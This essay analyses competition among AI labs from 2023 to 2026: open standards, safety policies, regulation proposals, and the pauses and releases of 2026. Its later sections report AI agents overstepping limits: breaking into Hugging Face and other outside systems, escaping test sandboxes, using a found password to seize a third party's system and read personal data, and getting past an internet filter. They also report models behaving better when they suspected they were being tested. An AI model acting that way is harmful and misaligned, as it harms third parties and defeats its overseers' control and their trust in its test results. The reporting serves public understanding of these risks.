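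The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a recent example from the AI industry of a format that spread this way. It connects AI models to outside tools and data, such as a company's files or calendar. Five AI applications and twenty tools could need 100 separate connectors without a common format, but only 25 implementations if each application and tool supports the same one.

Anthropic released MCP as open-source software in November 2024. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in April. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. By then, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools or data through the protocol.

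Anthropic did this while it was behind. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude in 2024, so Anthropic was the kind of firm that Katz and Shapiro expect to favour compatibility. OpenAI had tried earlier, from a much stronger position. In March 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4, it announced plugins, which connected outside services to ChatGPT. OpenAI had the most users at the time, and GPT-4 was at the start of the longest lead any model has held since, but OpenAI shut the plugins down about a year later.

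There is little sign that MCP gave Anthropic market power. Anthropic charges nothing for the protocol and no longer owns it. A company that has connected its files through MCP can use the same connectors with a competitor's model, which makes it easier to adopt Claude but also to switch away from it. Anthropic gained a say in the design and thousands of tools that it didn't have to build. But its rivals gained the same tools, so MCP does little to explain why a customer would choose Claude over their models.

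OpenAI's early lead helped it set a modest technical standard, the format in which software sends requests to a model. So many developers had written programs for this format that DeepSeek, Google and others built services that accept it too. This has made OpenAI easier to replace, because a developer can now try one of those services by changing little more than an address and a model name.

### Amodei's race to the top

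For safety practices, the main argument for leading is Amodei's "race to the top". By this he means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry. Rivals also feel pressure when recruits who chose Anthropic tell them which practice was the reason. Amodei compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works without central direction.

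Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. The race to the top works better for the leading company because it has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, contrary to a common assumption. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

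The footnote weakens the case for racing more than Amodei acknowledges. He compares the risk with Anthropic in the industry to the risk if Anthropic didn't exist, but a lab deciding how fast to move has to compare leading with following closely. Suppose the probability of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, 17% if it set a good example from just behind the leader, and 15% if it led without speeding up the field. Leading is then safer only if the resulting speedup raises the risk by less than two percentage points.

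Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and that it pushes its rivals into both races. He considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially since a lab can set an example from second place. He likes the effect on recruitment but suspects it is partly an illusion. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about, which would lead the companies they turn down to overestimate how much it matters.

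### Whether rivals have copied Anthropic

Published safety policies are the best-documented case. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI published their own in 2025. In June 2025, Amodei pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies similar to Anthropic's, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

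The order of events fits other labs imitating Anthropic, but governments were also pressing for these documents. Britain asked leading labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Google DeepMind released its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Other labs may well have used Anthropic's policy as a template when responding to government pressure.

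Any influence Anthropic had on those first policies didn't come from having the best model. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index until February 2024, and OpenAI had published its framework before then. This supports Amodei's footnote and Mowshowitz's point about second place.

Publishing a policy is also cheap. A rival that copies a practice just to keep recruits will do so only if copying costs less than losing them. If losing them would cost $50 million a year, the rival will publish a document but won't accept a six-week delay that costs $550 million. In 2025, Amodei doubted that rivals would always follow. CNA reports that he argued companies' incentive to disclose safety information might change as models became more powerful, and that legislation might then be necessary.

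Like Anthropic, OpenAI is trying to set an example. It has agreed to publish its models' scores on one measure of capability, although the figures are commercially sensitive, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

### What the labs want governments to require

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for any attempt to hack other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company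 fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. According to the text, it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law, but for now the accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

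Amodei welcomed the Accord but thinks promises are too weak, because a single company that went back on its commitments could endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. On 30 November he proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Labs would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
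- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, or its training and internal use, through a defined administrative process.
- Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators.
- A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably.
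- Regulators could block the training or use of models whose capabilities had passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to stop *full recursive self-improvement*, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei likens the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, because people would have time to study a new model before it helped to build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period itself, with an exemption for safety research.

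These principles go well beyond what Amodei asked for in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory tests of any model above a threshold of computing power. His proposal would have let the government block the release of a dangerous model, but it set no waiting period.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The test for crossing the first would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

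OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the $N$ correct next words the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in eight, its perplexity is a better 8. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports. A lab whose progress came mostly from better reasoning would therefore reach a perplexity threshold later than its models' abilities warranted. OpenAI also calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

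| | Who decides | What could slow a lab down | If a lab breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company, with shared standards | No limit on speed | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's principles | Congress and regulators | Waiting period and capability thresholds | Government can block training or release |
| Altman and Brockman | The labs, by agreement | Capability thresholds | Not specified |

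Altman called his proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Because the proposal relies on agreement among labs, it would raise the antitrust problem that a law avoids.

Earlier, in July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Siegler notes that other AI leaders endorsed the proposal even though, in his view, Google had fallen behind again by then.

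Anthropic also didn't need the top model to influence state law. Amodei says it helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The governors of California and New York signed theirs in September and December 2025, when OpenAI had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. In Washington, elections may matter more than any lab's rank. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans followed Trump's lead and did little to regulate AI, and that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

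### The charge of regulatory capture

A company can profit from a rule that makes its own work more expensive. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how. Suppose a firm makes 100 units for $8 each and sells them for $10 each, for a profit of $200. A new rule adds $0.50 to its unit cost but $2 to its smaller rivals' unit costs. The rivals raise their prices, which lets the firm charge $12. Even if it now sells only 80 units, its profit rises to $280. The firm doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss. But if the rule raised the firm's own unit cost by $2 too, its profit would fall to $160.

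David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made such an accusation in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. *Regulatory capture* means that rules or regulators come to serve the companies they should be controlling. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's law for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

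That exemption answers the simplest version of the charge well. If a rule covers only the most capable models, Anthropic and its closest competitors, all of them rich, pay to comply, while a start-up below the threshold pays nothing. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the rule raises Anthropic's own costs but not those of its smaller rivals.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that regulating frontier labs lets incumbents with large legal teams write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. A newcomer would face the rules as soon as it reached the frontier. But if it had spent $2 billion on a training run, $100 million for compliance would add only 5% to the bill. An agency that could delay its model for months would be a bigger threat.

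DeepSeek's V4 Pro apparently matched GPT-5 with far less computing power. A compute threshold set between the two would cover OpenAI's model and exempt DeepSeek's, which would be bad for safety and would not help OpenAI, the incumbent.

Amodei's positions on state law and liability also fit poorly with regulatory capture. A company trying to write rules for its own benefit would usually want them to override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that most state rules could exceed, and he doesn't think obeying it should shield a lab from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. However, a large company can cope with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small one, so the first position also has some advantage for large labs.

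The accusation is strongest for Amodei's proposals on foreign competitors. InfoCom reports that he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and take stricter measures against distillation. These measures would burden Anthropic's Chinese rivals far more than Anthropic itself. Anthropic would benefit commercially whether or not Amodei is right that they would allow time for a slowdown.

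The waiting period might instead hurt the leader most. If it applied to every model above a fixed level, all labs would lose the same amount of time and the leader would stay ahead. But Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier. Under a similar national rule, a rival that caught up after seven weeks, the median lead since 2024, could use its model for research immediately, while the leader would have to wait another 11 to 41 days. A lab trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for such a rule.

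HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) focuses more on who would do the testing. It claims that Anthropic's investors, founders and friends control the organisations that would serve as evaluators, and it quotes a parody that renames Amodei's essay "We Must Regulate My Competition". The claim goes much further than the known facts about METR's funding and family ties. But a rival would be right to object if Anthropic's associates controlled an evaluator whose report could stop the rival's training run. Amodei's principles allow government agencies to do the testing instead, and in June he called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

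Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently, answered Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. He accepts that the concern may be genuine but asks whether the industry should police itself. His question applies most directly to the Accord, because its six signatories, which include no smaller developers, will draw up standards that Congress may later copy into law. Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company, has a place at the meetings on these standards, so a company evidently doesn't need the best model to take part.

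## What labs did when slowing down was costly

Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. The *New York Times* reported that management had declared a "code red", and a month later it reported that Google was creating a faster route through its reviews of possible harms.

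Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard getting a fact wrong about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March anyway. In April, Bloomberg reported that reviewers had judged Bard not ready and that the head of their team had changed the assessment before passing it on. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and that senior managers had then approved a limited, experimental launch.

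Siegler describes Google as caught unprepared despite a head start of several years. Google stayed cautious until a rival offered a popular chatbot, then gave up part of its review process.

In a letter dated the day after Bard opened, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked every lab to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. The letter gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused, as Lawfare recounts. Altman said that April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but a lab can look much like it has paused when it is only between models.

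By 2025 the pressure was affecting safety testing at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported in April that the company was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain why existing tests took less time, but it doesn't explain as well why people had less time to look for dangers those tests didn't cover.

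In December 2025, OpenAI declared its own "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and put off work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. On 11 December, OpenAI regained the top score on Epoch AI's index.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

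In April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Under this version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

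These conditions make the clause stricter than a promise to match the least careful lab. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should know if it had used the clause, and there is no sign that it has. But the clause covers only less careful rivals, and doesn't commit OpenAI to stricter safeguards if a rival adopts them. In a repeated game, mutual restraint depends on labs rewarding restraint as well as punishing racing.

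The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition. Google's adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols. The framework recommends these safeguards for the whole industry because they protect society only if every relevant developer uses them. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this wording gives Google a reason to do more when its rivals do.

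Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe, regardless of what other labs did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and replaced it with regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding.

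According to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts his logic and finds that the most worrying part, because the promise disappeared without anyone lying or forcing the company to drop it.

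Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under that rule, Anthropic would be like the front-runner in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, which has room to slow down until its rival catches up. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so such a pause could last a few months at most.

Anthropic had already loosened its policy before 2026. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered its score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that a model was getting close to it, before reaching the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling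 on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy in force contained capability thresholds for the fourth level but no detailed evaluations for those warning signs. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

Altman said in September 2026 that policies of this kind had focused on the release of finished models. OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* also quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which is hard to reconcile with a clause that lets a lab loosen its safety requirements because of a rival's conduct.

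### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the same month it first had Mythos-class models, then kept the models from general release until June. Amodei gave these dates in October, in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints in full. The policy weakened just as the company's conduct became more cautious, so the text of a safety policy may be a poor guide to what a lab will do.

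Anthropic held back Claude Mythos without an accident to prompt it, because it had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in nearly all important software, including every major operating system and browser. In April it gave security firms access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair the software first. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the model the first since GPT-2 that a lab initially withheld from the public altogether. He believes Anthropic's account of the danger, partly because large technology companies were cooperating and a bluff would soon have backfired.

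Amodei says that Anthropic probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. OpenAI held first place in Epoch AI's public scores throughout those four months, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it was about level with OpenAI's best model. If Anthropic led by several months in February, it had little or no lead by the time the public could use the model.

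The financial loss is harder to judge. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters while most customers had no access to Mythos. The company was also short of chips, so it might not have been able to serve many more users, and it intended to sell the model eventually. In May, Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* described Anthropic as racing to get Mythos ready for the market while a few dozen organisations tested it.

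Rivals later copied the idea of giving defenders a head start. Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders on 30 September, according to Sada El-Balad's *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا.. المميزات والأسعار وطريقة الاستخدام*, and released it generally on 13 October. It did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, previewing it on 28 October and releasing it on 10 November, as Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) reports. Defenders had 13 days with each model, compared with about two months for Mythos. They may have needed less time once they had fixed the flaws that Mythos found, and Google may have had its own reasons for the arrangement. Still, no other rival came closer to matching Anthropic's decision.

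Other restrictions seem to have cost Anthropic business without changing its rivals' behaviour. Its filters for biological weapons block so many legitimate requests that, Amodei says, competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to biologists. He also says Anthropic was the first frontier company to refuse to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through third countries, and as far as he knows it is still the only one. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

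### The pauses of August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

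OpenAI later reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after slowing the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. The RL pause was therefore short, but two weeks is a meaningful loss when the best model typically stays in first place for seven weeks.

Anthropic didn't stop at the same time. In mid-August it disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. It had become less confident in its assessment of the risks because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A lab can still use a model it doesn't sell, and an analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought that if Anthropic kept going internally while its rivals slowed down, it would most likely reach AGI first.

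By early September Anthropic had paused some work too, after its models broke into outside systems. Its share prospectus describes four models that escaped their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A mistake during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model was given an impossible task, found a stored password, and used it to take control of a third party's system and read an individual's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company then suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

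The two labs paused within weeks of each other. Both had just discovered that their agents could break into real companies, which would be enough to explain why each paused, even if neither was following the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the slowdowns were a good first step but ad hoc, and that labs still needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

Siegler lists less flattering explanations for the August lull. The labs might have wanted to keep newcomers out or cut their spending before going public, or they might have run out of computing power. None of these rules out a safety motive. A lab short of computing power loses less by pausing, so the same safety concern would be more likely to make it pause.

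Meta seemed to be the exception in August, but a month later Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

### OpenAI's second pause and the releases that followed

In late September OpenAI paused work again, this time both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In its November essay, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards. OpenAI doesn't specify the cost or how long the pause lasted.

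On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up the gain from a better model but kept selling its existing one, GPT-6 Astra.

The two largest rivals kept releasing models:

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
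| 30 September | Google gives selected cyber defenders Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October | Google releases Argon generally |
| 28 October | Google gives selected cyber defenders Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google releases Carbon generally |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

Google also released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday work, in November, according to its *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). That made four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 a few days before OpenAI's pause, so the release wasn't a response to the pause.

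Google was partly catching up. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* describes Argon as an attempt to recover ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sada El-Balad reports that Argon scored below GPT-6 Astra on one test of long software projects and below three competitors on a test of command-line work. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule lets a firm that is behind race to catch up, so Argon's release is compatible with both pacing and racing.

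That defence is weaker for Neon. According to Freedom Bunker, Google claims that Neon ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, had already said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Other labs can keep holding back only if a lab that has caught up slows down too, and Google has not announced a slowdown. According to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026), Google says it checked Argon for misuse and misalignment under its Frontier Safety Framework. But a lab can pass every check in that framework without slowing down.

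The labs also kept competing on price. Google sold Argon at half its standard rate until the end of November. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic cut the price of Fable from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, which made it cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

### What Anthropic held back in the autumn

Anthropic deliberately limited some research abilities in the model that underlies both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These abilities could directly speed up AI development, and Anthropic held them at about the level of Opus 5.5 during training, as Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports. Other abilities kept improving, including coding. On a test of whether software maintainers would accept a model's code, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 45.5% for Opus 5.5. AI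 researchers spend much of their time writing code, so a model can help them more even if its research skills don't improve. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown how much progress the limit prevented.

The November models were also less likely to attempt the kind of escape that had led to the summer's pauses. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weak environment on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that the new models also suspected more often that they were being tested. They may therefore have behaved better partly because they thought they were being watched, and Anthropic admits that this makes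 it harder to predict how they will behave outside tests.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The run hadn't started, though some headlines called the delay a halt to training. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic used the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It also built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Reassigning people who would otherwise have built the next model is a more tangible sacrifice than delaying it,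 although secure systems also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

Customers wouldn't have noticed the delay. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 without interruption before announcing the delay. The cost of starting a training run late should appear months afterwards, when the finished model would have gone on sale. That date hasn't arrived yet, so the autumn's sales can't show this cost.

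Two other measures affect Anthropic's products and research sooner. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. The release pause began after the November models were already on sale and will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse.

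Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. Staff can keep using the old model in the meantime, so the amount of work they lose depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would let them get 20% more done, they lose 2.8 days of work at the old pace by waiting 14 days, and would lose 12 to 18 days by waiting 60 to 90 days, the range Amodei wants the law to require. If the new model would double their output, they would lose two full weeks of work even with the 14-day wait. The rule therefore slows research only a little now, but would slow it much more in the situation it is meant for, when each model greatly speeds up work on the next.

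The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model. The embedded evaluators could do both if Anthropic let them, and Amodei has suggested that an evaluator might judge which research is exempt.

Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule both went further than thezvi had expected of the company acting alone, but no rival matched either. OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay and announced no new delay.

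### The episodes compared

Each lab acted unilaterally in every case below. The last column covers what other labs had done by the beginning of December.

| Episode in 2026 | What the lab gave up | Followed an incident? | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Four months of general sales and, it says, much of its lead | No | Partly: Google later gave defenders 13 days |
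| OpenAI pauses some RL training, August | Two weeks of training, and a later start to its largest run | Yes | Partly: Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents |
| Anthropic keeps Model 2 internal, August | Sales of the model, but not its use in research | No known incident | OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra |
| Anthropic suspends some evaluations and RL environments, August | Some training and testing | Yes | OpenAI had already paused |
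| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Training and evaluation, for an unstated time | Yes | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A planned October release | No, it followed internal tests | No |
| Anthropic limits Fable 5.2's research abilities, November | Some help with AI research | No known incident | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | At least six weeks | No, by its own account | No |
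| Anthropic pauses general releases, November | Sales of new frontier models | No known incident | No |
| Anthropic adopts the 14-day rule, November | Two weeks' use of each new model in capability research | No | No |

The ten rows are less evidence than they appear to be, because they all concern just two companies and several are parts of the same decision. "No" in the last column means that no rival announced a comparable step, so a rival that slowed down quietly would look the same in the table as one that didn't respond.

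Most of the dates and costs come from the labs themselves, which are more likely to publicise a delay that makes them look responsible than one caused by a failed training run. The labs also choose which reasons to give. Google abandoned the release of Gemini 3.5 Pro in September, a decision that would look like restraint if Google had given a safety reason. The public record doesn't include plans that a lab dropped in private, such as any delay that managers approved and then cancelled because a rival announced a new model.

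## Calculation, market pressure or mistake

Between 2023 and 2026, labs occasionally paused, sometimes at a real sacrifice, but mostly they kept racing. Their leaders may have weighed the likely outcomes and concluded that racing serves their aims. Competition may leave them little choice. They may be wrong about what they stand to gain, or they may race largely because everyone keeps saying there is a race. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same lab, but each implies something different about what would make it slow down.

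### The bet on a careful lab

Tan's "saviour premium" gives a leader who sincerely fears AI a reason to race if he thinks someone will build it soon and trusts his own lab more than the others. Suppose he puts the danger at 10% if his lab gets there first and 20% if its rival does. At a moderate pace, his lab has a 40% chance of being first, so the overall danger is 16%. If racing raises that chance to 60%, the danger falls to 14%. Racing is then safer, provided the haste itself adds less than two percentage points to the danger.

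The rival's leader can make the same calculation. If both labs race, neither improves its chance of being first, and their haste only adds danger. Both leaders may believe that their own lab is the more careful one, but at most one of them is right. Racing also does little good if the difference in care is small. With dangers of 18% and 20%, the more careful lab would reduce the overall danger by only 0.4 percentage points if it raced alone.

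A lab that was really making this bet would slow down if it learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into outside companies. The bet also implies that a lab should step aside for a more careful rival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and in January 2026 Amodei estimated that AGI was roughly that close.

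No lab has dropped out of the race in favor of another. Perhaps none considers any rival careful enough. But if a lab accepted that a rival was safer and still raced it, safety could not be its reason for racing.

### When slower labs shrink

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) explains what firms do without assuming anything about their managers' foresight. In its best-known example, travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with planning that none of them did. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive whether or not they planned well. If slower labs run out of money and researchers, the surviving labs will be fast ones, whether their founders love the technology, fear China or want to get rich.

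This kind of selection takes time. Suppose two labs start with equal revenue, and the racing lab's revenue doubles every year while the slower lab's grows by half. The racing lab has 70% of their combined revenue after three years and 91% after eight. Only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, so selection by customers alone would have left slower labs with a good share of the business.

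Employees and investors can act much faster. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had not said that it wanted slower progress, but any board that did would have to expect a similar reaction. Pressure also comes from the wider economy. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a decision that cost the labs money would probably affect the whole American economy.

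Market pressure does not seem to fully explain the race. If it did, a lab that slowed down would lose money and staff, but Anthropic's revenue grew quickly while it held Mythos back. This is weak evidence because Anthropic was also short of chips. Meta and Google are also well protected from investors, since Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Google has its advertising income. Both companies could withstand falling behind for a while, so their haste needs another explanation, such as a fear that AI will eventually take their existing customers.

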